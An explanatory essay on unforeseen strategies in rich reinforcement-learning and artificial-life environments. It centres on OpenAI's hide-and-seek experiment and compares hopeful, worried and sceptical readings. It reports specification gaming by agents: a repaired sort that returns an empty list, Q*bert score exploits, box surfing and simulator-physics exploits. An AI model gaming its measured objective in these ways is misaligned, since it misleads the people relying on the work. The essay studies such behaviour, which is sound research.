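# Unforeseen strategies from rich environments: the case for hope and the case for worry

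## What a rich environment is, and what counts as an unforeseen strategy

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that observes a setting, chooses actions and receives the results. Its environment consists of the setting's rules, the objects and tools in it, the tasks on offer and any other agents. A rich environment has so many variations, objects, tools, tasks or rivals that many different strategies can work, and agents sometimes find strategies that their designers never thought of. Researchers have recorded cases since the early 1990s in simulated creatures, video games and robots, and more recently in agents that run on large language models, but they disagree about whether to welcome such strategies.

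### How an agent learns

A simulated four-legged robot that is supposed to walk receives an observation at each step, such as the angles of its joints and which feet touch the ground. It then takes an action, which is a set of forces for its motors. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a new observation and a number called the reward, such as how many centimetres the body has moved forward. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, without demonstrations of how to walk. At first the policy produces more or less random twitches, and training then makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely.

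Training pushes up the reward added over time, not just the reward of the next step. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form: the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a centimetre gained ten steps from now is worth about a third of a centimetre gained at once. The designer wants a walk, but the formula rewards only centimetres gained, with no term for the use of legs, and many unforeseen strategies arise from this difference.

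*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines "environment" more narrowly, as the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each next state after an action. The reward, the starting conditions and the time limit make up the task. One environment can then support any number of tasks, since the same robot on the same floor could walk, patrol or stand on one leg. This split is useful for sorting benchmarks, but for studying unforeseen strategies it makes more sense to count the tasks as part of the environment, because the presence of one task can determine whether an agent ever solves another.

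### Five kinds of richness

The simplest kind of richness is random variation in the setting, such as a floor that is sometimes slippery or objects that turn up in new places. Co-Reyes and colleagues call this dynamism and define it by the entropy, or unpredictability, of what happens next. In one of their tasks, an agent had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. It was rewarded only for a finished salad and was not returned to a starting position after a failure. In a static world, the agent rarely received any reward and got stuck in the corners. Agents did much better when the world kept changing by itself, even when they were later tested in the original, less changeable version of the task. This is probably because a changing world brings an unskilled agent into situations it would never have reached through its own actions. The result is good evidence that variation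 helps agents learn a task somebody has already chosen, but it doesn't establish whether variation helps them invent anything.

In a detailed physics simulation, a body with mass, friction and momentum can roll, vibrate or topple, whether or not anyone planned for it. Each of these movements is an affordance, something the environment makes possible, and so is every error in the simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes soft simulated robots in a program that used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Very small bodies sank into the ground between steps, and the software pushed them out, which sent them drifting quickly across the floor.

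A setting can also offer many tasks. Skills from one task may then help in another, which researchers call transfer, and easy tasks can reward the early steps toward a harder skill.

A wide choice of tools matters most for language-model agents. Luo and colleagues point out that such an agent's action may be a piece of text or a call to another program, whose reply takes the place of physics. An agent that can make five calls, each to any of twenty tools, has 3.2 million possible sequences of calls, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

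Other adapting agents are the one kind of richness that a designer need not build by hand. When one agent improves, the others face a harder problem, and as they adapt, the first agent's problem gets harder too. The resulting sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum. The simplest way to produce one is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and the best-documented example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, compare such contests to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that competition between species is a major driver of evolution.

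### Three kinds of surprise

A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though it carries out its instructions exactly. Lehman and colleagues note that for many programs, the only way to know the outcome is to run them. Their collection holds 32 anecdotes from digital evolution, a method that breeds programs or simulated bodies by copying the better ones with random changes. They chose these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so the collection shows that surprises happen but gives little idea of how often.

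Some surprises are simply good solutions. One team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so it searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Other surprises depend on something the environment allows that its designer did not know about. An agent from the University of Freiburg, playing the Atari game Q\*bert, found a sequence of moves after which the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, raising the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had never heard of the bug.

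In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, an agent meets the measured objective without achieving what the objective was meant to measure. Researchers once gave an automatic repair program a faulty sorting routine and tests that checked whether the output was in order. The "repaired" routine always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no items out of order.

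These labels describe how an act relates to somebody's purposes and knowledge, so a single act can fit all of them. In another of the anecdotes, researchers used an evolutionary search to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box. The search found a fast sweep that struck the box at just the right angle to force the fingers apart, leaving the box firmly in their grip. To an engineer who needs a damaged robot to go on working, this is a useful invention. It also relies on an affordance that nobody had noticed, since the locked fingers would give way under a blow. For an experimenter who wanted to know what an arm can do without grasping, it is specification gaming, because the search raised the score without answering that question.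 Lehman and colleagues group it with the bugs, though other classifications would also be reasonable.

"Unforeseen" is relative in the same way. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a significant departure from what the experimenter expected, which they accept is subjective. The Q\*bert agent found a second exploit, in which it lured an enemy off the platform by jumping to its own death, which the game for some reason did not count as a lost life. The two tricks are equally strange, but the second bug was already known, so only the first was news to people who knew the game. Hindsight also makes surprise harder to judge, because almost any trick looks obvious once somebody has explained it. Calling a strategy unforeseen therefore means little unless the writer specifies who did not expect it and what they knew at the time.

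### Another meaning of "emergent"

Researchers often call such strategies emergent, meaning that no one programmed, demonstrated or directly rewarded them. Writers on language models use the word differently. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A common example is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. This definition depends on model size rather than on whether anyone foresaw the ability, so it can include abilities that a model's makers had hoped for. It does not cover the elbow-walking robot, which developed its strategy without getting any bigger.

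Researchers have long argued over whether the jumps in ability as models get larger are real. Some jumps vanish when the scoring gives partial credit for nearly right answers. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find that others remain, and they report an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that partly reconciles the two views. Near the size at which the jump appears, separate training runs of the same model tend either to succeed or to fail outright, but the chance of success rises smoothly with size.

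In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that neither a sudden jump nor an observer's surprise is enough to establish emergence. In physics and biology, emergence requires a new and simpler description that predicts a system's behaviour without the fine detail, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without following each molecule. Few of the strategies that agents have found would meet this standard, because hardly anyone has collected the evidence it requires about the agents' inner workings. The looser sense of emergence concerns only where a behaviour came from, which is what matters to a designer who wants to know what the design left out.

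### Origins in artificial life

All of this appeared decades ago in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers. Its programs mostly evolve over generations, whereas a reinforcement learner adjusts a single policy, but in both cases an automatic search explores whatever the environment allows.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves. Thomas Ray, a biologist, seeded it with one program of 80 instructions that could only reproduce. He gave the programs no target or score. They competed for memory and processor time, and copying occasionally introduced errors. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time the system ran without crashing.

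The first parasites arose when a change to one bit in one instruction turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and passed on only those 45, without the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra stopped programs only from overwriting each other's memory, not from running the code in it, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine. Programs that resisted the parasites came next, followed by a parasite that got round the resistance. Hyper-parasites then captured the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Programs that could reproduce only in groups arose among the hyper-parasites, and eventually so did a cheater of 27 instructions that exploited the groups. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told Messenger,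 a University of Delaware publication. The environment was fairly bare at the start, and the programs supplied most of its richness.

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, did set a target. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), he bred creatures made of simulated blocks, in populations of several hundred, to swim, walk, jump or follow a light. He scored movement on land by average speed over ten simulated seconds, which is nearly the same as the reward for the walking robot above. Early populations grew tall and stiff and fell over, and some added a somersault to cover more ground, so Sims had to let each body settle before the timing began. Jumpers got into the air by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision software. Once he had closed such loopholes, the same procedure produced paddlers, water snakes and creatures that crawled like inchworms.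 In a companion project, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), he bred creatures by having them compete with one another.

The most careful experiment, published in 2003, used Avida, a platform whose digital organisms get extra processor time for performing logical operations on strings of bits. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied how the hardest of nine operations, a test of whether two strings match, could evolve. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only the hardest was, even though those populations tried more variants on average. No particular easier operation was essential, since 124 of 360 populations still succeeded when any one or two of them went unrewarded. In the population the team studied most closely, the hardest operation relied on 35 instructions,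 22 of which also served simpler operations. The experiment clearly shows that rewarding many tasks can make a difficult result reachable. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful stepping stones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair reply as biology, but it also means that the researchers chose the final operation and rewarded many of the steps toward it, while the organisms evolved their own ways of performing them.

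People tend to take one of three views of results like these. The hopeful view is that agents in rich environments can invent useful things that no designer could have specified, so richer environments are a way to make agents more capable. The worrying view is that the same search finds loopholes and harmful strategies just as readily, and that nobody can list them in advance. The sceptical view is that most of what looks like discovery was already in the design, the reward or the training data, and that the surprise comes more from the observer's expectations than from what the agent did.

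## The hide-and-seek experiment

All three views draw on the same experiment by the AI company OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Over several hundred million games, the agents developed six strategies, each a response to the one before. The researchers had not expected the last two.

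### The rules of the game

The arena is a square floor in a physics simulator, where objects have weight, collide and block the view. Each team has one to three agents. The program generates fixed walls and rooms at random and scatters movable objects among them. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body. It can also turn, grab an object in front of it and drag it, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents see what is in front of them if nothing blocks the view, and their range sensors measure the distance to nearby surfaces.

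A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and neither team receives any reward during this period. At each later step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers receive the opposite. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for straying far outside the play area, but they gave no reward for touching a box, building a wall or climbing a ramp.

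The agents started with random behaviour and improved through self-play. Average reward is a poor measure of progress in such a game, because it stays the same if hiders and seekers improve at the same rate, just as it would if both teams had stopped learning. The researchers therefore had to look at what the agents were doing with the objects.

### How each strategy created the next problem

The seekers first learned to chase and the hiders to run away. Hiders in the open were easy to see, so blocking the seekers' view helped them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using the preparation phase to build forts from boxes or block a room's doorways with them. They also locked the boxes so the seekers couldn't drag them away.

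Chasing stopped working once the hiders had built a fort. Ramps had been little use while the hiders were running around, but now a seeker could use one to get over the wall and see everyone inside. After roughly another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in.

The hiders found an answer after only about 10 million more games. Before building their fort, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there, or took them inside. They probably learned this so quickly because they already knew how to drag and lock boxes.

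Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, none of the first four strategies surprised the team. Training continued for some 270 million games before the seekers found a use for ramps they could not move. A seeker would drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it across the floor to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing and date it to about 380 million games after training began. "We were definitely surprised by things like that," Bowen Baker, who led the project, told the magazine.

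After about 458 million games, by Quanta Magazine's count, the hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, which left the seekers with nothing to ride. Baker and colleagues judged that this arena allowed only a limited range of strategies and that agents would probably not get beyond these six.

The experiment became the standard example of an autocurriculum because nobody planned the order in which the agents learned these strategies. Learning to use ramps helps seekers only after hiders have built forts, and hiding the ramps helps hiders only if seekers climb them.

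### What made box surfing possible

An agent in the simulation can grab the box it is standing on and pull it along. The agents have no legs. The simulator moves them by applying force directly to their bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground, and nothing pushes back on the object underneath. A person standing on a crate can't move it across the floor by walking, because each step pushes the crate the other way.

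The movement rule is a reasonable shortcut on a flat floor. It makes a difference only when an agent is on top of a box, and the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. A seeker also has little reason to climb one until the hiders have adapted by sheltering in forts and locking the ramps far away. Someone testing the arena by watching the first 100 million games would have had no reason to suspect the rule, even though seekers could have exploited it from the first game.

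### How much training it took, and how much variety

The network that chose the actions was small, with 1.6 million parameters in the default run. That run reached ramp defence after 34 hours and 132.3 million games, or nearly 32 billion steps of experience at 240 steps a game. This game count is somewhat higher than the 110 million implied by the sequence above, so the counts for each stage are best read as rough. In Thor Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Baker put the total at nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running at once.

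The result also depended on batch size, the amount of experience the program collects before each adjustment of the policy. OpenAI reported in its post about the experiment that larger batches sharply reduced training time, but above a certain size they made little difference to the number of games needed. With the two smallest batches, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games allotted. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of which actions helped, and a half-built fort doesn't hide anyone, so the benefit of the early steps was probably lost in the noise.

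A toy game from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, makes the difficulty precise. Two players play up to n rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The first player scores only by winning every round, and any loss or draw ends the game. With random play the chance of scoring is

(1/3)ⁿ

For ten rounds, that is one game in 59,049. Training backward from the last round avoids the problem because the learner always practises a step whose value it can already detect. The number of games needed then grows in proportion to n rather than 3ⁿ.

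Chen and colleagues applied the idea to a simpler version of hide-and-seek. They started many games from situations the agents had already reached, choosing those where the agents' estimates of success were still uncertain or changing fast, such as a hider standing next to a box. All four strategies up to ramp defence appeared, with half the experience that ordinary self-play required. This is good evidence that the early sequence is repeatable, though one of the researchers, Yi Wu, had also worked on the original experiment. It also suggests that the original agents spent much of their enormous amount of play reaching the right situations by chance.

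Fewer stages also emerged when Baker and colleagues randomised less of the arena, and the random walls made the most difference. They did not isolate the reason, but a plausible one is that a fixed layout lets hiders rely on one memorised routine, such as taking the nearest box to the same doorway every time. If the walls keep changing, hiders need a more general way of handling objects.

### Competition compared with curiosity

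An opponent is not the only way to get an agent to explore. A designer can also reward novelty itself, which researchers call curiosity or intrinsic motivation. In the count-based form of this method, the program keeps a tally N(s) of how often the agent has been in each state s and pays a bonus that shrinks as the tally grows, commonly in proportion to

1/√N(s)

Baker and colleagues trained agents in the arena on such a bonus, with no hiding or seeking. They also tried random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose settings are random and fixed. It predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, so its error can serve as the bonus.

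The outcome depended heavily on what counted as a state. When a state consisted only of the boxes' positions, agents moved the boxes because nothing else earned a reward, but they did so with no obvious purpose. When a state included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, agents could reach new states in many other ways and did much less with the boxes. The hide-and-seek agents built shelters under the same conditions. OpenAI concluded that competition would be a more scalable way to produce skills that people care about as environments get larger.

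That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison favours competition in one respect. The curious agents had no reason to build shelters, because no other agent was looking for them. The researchers also judged behaviour partly by whether it made sense to a human observer. An opponent clearly steers exploration toward behaviour that people recognise, but it is harder to say whether it leads to more invention overall, because nobody counted the odd things that the curious agents did with boxes.

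### Five tests of transfer

If the agents had learned how to use tools in general, their skills should have helped them on other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that had first trained with count-based curiosity and agents trained from scratch.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Did hide-and-seek training beat both alternatives? |
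|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Keep track of moving objects that go out of sight | No |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Yes, slightly |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in the right order | Yes, slightly |
| Construction from blueprint | Move boxes to marked places | Yes, slightly |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter of boxes around an object | No |

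The failure on shelter construction is the most telling, since these agents had built shelters in many millions of games. OpenAI attributed it to the agents' skills being "entangled". During hide-and-seek, an agent drags a box as part of a routine that also involves its teammates, the approaching seekers and the time left to prepare. Further training could not easily separate the dragging from the rest, at least not with few samples. Baker and colleagues conjectured that the gains on the other tasks came from reusing the network's representations of objects, which are easier to transfer than skills. They expected broader transfer from more diverse environments, where agents would have to use the same skill in many contexts.

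Evolution can fit a creature to one niche, while people and some other animals can work out what to do in a situation they have never met. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether experiments like hide-and-seek were meant to imitate the first or the second. The transfer tests suggest that hide-and-seek mostly produced behavior fitted to one niche.

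### The tricks nobody wanted

The agents also found ways to win that the researchers would have preferred to avoid. OpenAI showed these in videos, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the captions. Hiders could remove a ramp entirely by exploiting the simulator's contact physics, and seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. Before the researchers added the penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly.

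Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give more detail about the runaways in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues. The first version of the arena had no boundary, so hiders could use their head start to grab a wall and back away from the seekers forever, with the wall as a shield. The researchers then enclosed the arena and punished agents for going too far. Dharna and colleagues write that this strategy always won, whereas OpenAI described it as rare in a caption. Both may be right, since a strategy can be unbeatable and still hard to find. Dharna and colleagues also explain that the ramps disappeared because the hiders pushed them into a corner of the arena at just the right angle and forced them through the wall.

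Box surfing is also on the list of unwanted behaviour, although it is the fifth of the six strategies that made the experiment famous. Like the robot arm's trick with its locked gripper, it fits both descriptions. Surfing takes several steps in the right order and solves a hard problem that an opponent created, but it works only because of a movement rule that does not apply to real bodies. Endless running does not depend on a flaw in the physics. A hider that carries a wall away across an unlimited plain is hiding very effectively, and the designers objected only because this ended the game they wanted to study.

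In an appendix, Baker and colleagues describe another game in the same kind of arena, where the hiders had to protect food. The hiders learned to trap the seekers instead of just guarding the food, which the researchers found "completely surprising". They had already seen all kinds of behaviour from such agents, but their experience with one game did not let them foresee what would happen in a similar one.

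### Later attempts

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, tried to reproduce the strategies with agents that could fly. They left out the ramps, which flying agents don't need, and added windows and doorways that the hiders could block. Only chasing and fort building clearly appeared. The researchers also designed four increasingly difficult levels and rewarded hiders for closing each opening, so the forts were not emergent in the sense meant here.

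Without the levels, the hiders only ever ran away. But the agents trained for just 3.3 million steps, which is too few to show whether forts would eventually have emerged without a designer's help. Kamal and colleagues compare their figures with "25 million steps" for the original forts, when the original figure was 25 million games of 240 steps each. That is about 6 billion steps, more than a thousand times as many as their agents had.

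*AgentGarten* (October 2026), a technical report from the group MirroS, describes a very different version of the game, played by agents that run on a pretrained model. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only rendered images of what is in front of it and acts by writing short computer programs. After every round of five games, the agents review what went wrong and add lessons to a file that they can use in later rounds. Hiders were building shelters from panels by the fourth round (within 20 games), and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth (within 50 games). One seeker fell short on its first jump, moved the ramp closer and tried again.

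The report's abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency over the millions of games in 2019, but its main text rightly warns against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents began with random networks and had to discover that objects could be useful. A model trained on text and images from the web has already learned what ramps and barricades are for. Its training data very probably also included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which thousands of web pages describe. *AgentGarten* tests whether an agent can turn such knowledge into successful action in an unfamiliar body, which is difficult but different from inventing the strategy.

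### Three readings of the same result

The most important fact for the hopeful view is how little the designers had to specify. The agents were rewarded only according to who could see whom and had no examples to copy, yet they learned to build, climb and barricade, and then went two stages further than the designers thought the arena allowed. Danny Lange, then head of AI at the video game company Unity Technologies, wondered in Quanta Magazine whether agents with more tools would invent a ladder. Baker told Benson that agents in a world much more like ours might "solve problems we don't yet have solutions for". The transfer tests are the main challenge to this view, because an invention has limited value if the agent cannot use it outside the game.

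The case for worry is that experts built this world themselves, kept it simple and still did not know what it permitted. After they closed off the endless running, the agents found other flaws in the physics. Box surfing took 380 million games to appear, so a long period of predictable behaviour did not guarantee that it would stay predictable. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Hide-and-seek supports this view, because the training did not distinguish a clever use of a ramp from an abuse of the simulator. Nothing was at stake in these games, and the researchers could watch every one and change the rules, which will not be true of every setting.

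A sceptic can point out that the designers provided objects suited to building, ramps suited to climbing, a lock button and time to prepare. They had more or less expected four of the six strategies, and the other two depended on an unrealistic movement rule. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work after similar successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. The sceptical reading explains why forts and ramps turned up, and it fits well with the bounded strategy space. It explains box surfing less well, because the designers did not know that the arena they had built allowed it.

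## The hopeful view: varied worlds teach agents to invent

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has tried it, and an untrained agent would almost never try the behaviours most worth discovering. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare this problem to teaching a pigeon to bowl. A trainer who withholds food until the bird does something like bowling will wait a very long time. Researchers who hope rich environments will lead to useful inventions propose putting the learner in a world where the steps toward a difficult behaviour are worth something in themselves.

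### Why intermediate steps matter so much

Suppose that a useful trick takes ten actions in a row, and that an untrained agent has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right action each time. The chance of performing the whole trick by luck is

(1/10)¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

An agent would average 0.04 successes in 380 million tries, roughly the number of hide-and-seek games played before box surfing appeared. About 96 in 100 agents would finish training without a success to learn from.

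Now suppose that the first five actions also pay off by themselves. The agent will stumble on them about once in 100,000 tries. Once they have become a habit, the other five take about another 100,000, so 200,000 tries do the work of 10 billion. If every single action paid, about 100 tries would be enough. In general, a trick of n actions with b options each, split into k equal stages that each pay, takes about

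k × b^(n/k)

tries instead of bⁿ.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the agent learns each stage from one success and then performs it reliably. An agent that gets the first half right only one time in ten would need a million tries to find the second half. The early reward must also encourage behavior that helps with the later stage, or the agent will learn a habit that gets in its way.

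A designer can reward the intermediate steps by hand, but only if they already know the strategy. Having the agent occasionally act at random doesn't help much either. Johanson and colleagues point out that the chance of any particular new sequence of actions still falls exponentially with its length, and that more sophisticated exploration methods have the same problem when the target is far from the agent's current behavior. They prefer environments that let agents "explore by exploitation", where an agent does whatever earns the most reward at the moment and changes around it keep altering what that is.

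### Obstacle courses

The best-known single-agent test of this idea used simulated obstacle courses. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three bodies: a two-legged walker that could not move sideways, a short-legged quadruped, and a humanoid with 21 motorised joints. A program generated a new course for every run, with hurdles, gaps, hills, walls to steer around or platforms to duck under. The agents sensed their own joints and received measurements of the ground ahead.

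Nearly all the reward came from forward speed. Small extra terms discouraged wasted effort and, depending on the body, bad posture, leaving the track or falling over. Each body's reward stayed the same on every terrain and included nothing for jumping or crouching. The walker still learned to leap over gaps, crouch under platforms and clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and did so consistently when the team repeated the training. The four-legged body learned to distinguish obstacles it could climb from ones it had to walk around.

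Hurdles of different heights give an agent intermediate steps. Random twitching will not carry a body over a tall hurdle, but it might carry it over a very low one, and an agent that can clear low hurdles is partway to clearing higher ones. Heess and colleagues found that the walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles gradually got higher than on courses that mixed high and low hurdles at random.

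Variety should also remove solutions that work only by accident. For example, an agent might learn a hop of fixed length that clears hurdles exactly two metres apart. On a course with that spacing, the hop earns as much reward as a proper jump, so training does not favour the jump. If the spacing changes every time and the hop works on only one course in ten, it earns about a tenth as much, so training strongly favours jumping. To test this, Heess and colleagues compared agents trained on hurdles with agents trained on flat ground under changes in friction, slope, surface and motor strength. The hurdle-trained agents tended to cope better, with a clear advantage in some of the tests.

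But varying the environment eliminates only the tricks that depend on the parts that vary. Box surfing survived in hide-and-seek even though the walls and boxes changed from game to game, because the movement rule it relied on stayed the same. A flaw in the reward would also survive if every version of the environment shared it.

The humanoid's results were less encouraging and differed widely between training runs with the same settings. Heess and colleagues found that a body with so many joints was prone to exploit loosely described tasks, and some of its gaits were entertaining but ugly. They do not claim that variety alone is enough. The jumping was also predictable, since the courses included hurdles. The experiment shows that a designer can get complex skills without describing or rewarding each one, which is necessary for invention but not sufficient.

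### Opponents and trading partners

Heess and colleagues still had to design the obstacles. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) argue in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that competing agents can develop behaviour far more complex than the environment they started in. Their example is Go, which has simple rules but takes complex strategies to win. As in hide-and-seek, evenly matched opponents keep the difficulty about right at every stage.

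The team tested this with four games between two simulated bodies: a race to opposite ends of a field, a version of the race in which one body blocks the other's way, sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout. The winner generally gained 1,000 points, and the loser lost 1,000. Blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners then learned to duck. Some sumo wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads, while another stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its rival charged. Kickers moved quickly left and right in front of the ball to fool the defender.

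Competition couldn't get the agents started, however. A body that can't stand up will almost never score a goal by accident, so the reward for winning gives it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a reward for basics such as standing and moving forward, and faded it out over roughly the first 10–15% of training:

reward = α × (reward for basic movement) + (1 − α) × (reward for winning)

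Here α falls steadily to 0, and the reward for winning arrives only at the end of a game. When the team kept the starter reward throughout, the wrestlers only stood and moved toward the centre of the ring, and they lost clearly to wrestlers that had gone on to train for victory alone. The team also gave defenders in the shootout permanent bonuses for touching the ball and staying upright, because this made their play look more realistic. Most of the complexity came from the opponents, but the designers also used rewards to teach basic movement and refine some of the play.

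The choice of opponent also mattered. When agents always faced the latest version of their rival, one side tended to get so far ahead that the other could not recover. Humanoid wrestlers trained this way won 25% of their test matches, compared with 63% for wrestlers that faced versions drawn from the more recent half of training. Kickers never learned to kick if the starting positions of the ball and players varied widely from the beginning of training, but if the positions were fixed, they learned to kick the ball only from that one place. Gradually increasing the variation solved both of the kickers' problems.

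One result suggests that the skills were useful outside the games. A sumo wrestler placed alone in the weakest simulated wind that the researchers tried stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. This is a clearer success than the hide-and-seek agents had on their new tasks, probably because the wrestlers had already practised staying up while being pushed.

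Other agents can create opportunities without being opponents. In Fruit Market, the simulated world that Johanson and colleagues built, agents learned from scratch to produce, trade and eat fruit. Prices came to reflect local supply, so the same fruit cost more in some regions than in others. Some agents then became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. This strategy was not available when training began, because there are no price differences to exploit until other agents have learned to trade.

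The merchants were new to the simulation but already familiar to economists, and the team had built the environment to see whether ordinary economic behaviour would emerge. Johanson and colleagues also doubt that a complex environment is enough to produce innovation. In a thought experiment, they place 100 capable agents that can talk to one another in a realistic simulated world. They argue that the agents won't innovate unless they have something to gain from new behaviour.

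### Systems that keep inventing

Agents playing hide-and-seek apparently stopped finding new strategies after six, which limits the game's use as a source of inventions. Some researchers therefore aim for open-ended systems. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. These can range from aircraft designs to the successive policies of a learning agent.

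To make this precise, they imagine an observer who studies everything the system has produced up to time t and then predicts what it will produce at a later time T. The expected error of that prediction is E(t, T). The two conditions are:

- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later time T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T).
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, E(t′, T) < E(t, T).

Novelty means that something harder to predict always comes later, and learnability means that studying more of the past always improves the prediction. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer eventually learns the statistics of the static and can learn nothing more. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated random patterns, it is always new but not learnable, because studying the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

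Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs could be open-ended to an engineering student, meaningless to a mouse and familiar to a far more advanced alien. This fits the earlier point that a strategy is unforeseen only relative to what somebody knew, but the definition also requires that people can make sense of the surprise afterwards.

Hughes and colleagues treat AdA, an agent from 2023, as open-ended for a limited time. It trained in XLand2, a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, and a program kept choosing the variants that would teach the agent most. AdA learned to handle an ever wider range of tasks it had not trained on, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A larger agent and a larger set of tasks each extended the range. Even 25 billion variants did not keep surprising people indefinitely, which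 suggests that the number of variants is a poor measure of richness when they all come from the same template.

POET, a system from 2019, pairs each agent in a population with its own terrain, keeps changing the terrains, and periodically moves agents from one terrain to another. Some agents crossed terrain that agents trained directly on it could not, because they had first learned something useful elsewhere. The earlier terrain served as a halfway point, like the five-step reward, but no one chose it for that purpose. POET will also run out of new challenges once its agents can cross every terrain that its generator can describe.

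By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended, since an observer who had fully learned the collection would find nothing new in the model's output. Hughes and colleagues propose combining such models with open-ended search, because the models have learned much about what people find interesting and could steer the search toward it. They also argue that people must at least be able to understand and control any such system, partly because a system that people can't follow is no longer learnable to them.

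### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a more ambitious case. David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that a system can become competent at most of what people do by imitating them, but that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. Human data good enough to improve a strong system is also running out. An agent's own experience doesn't have this problem, because a more capable agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would.

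AlphaProof was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step.

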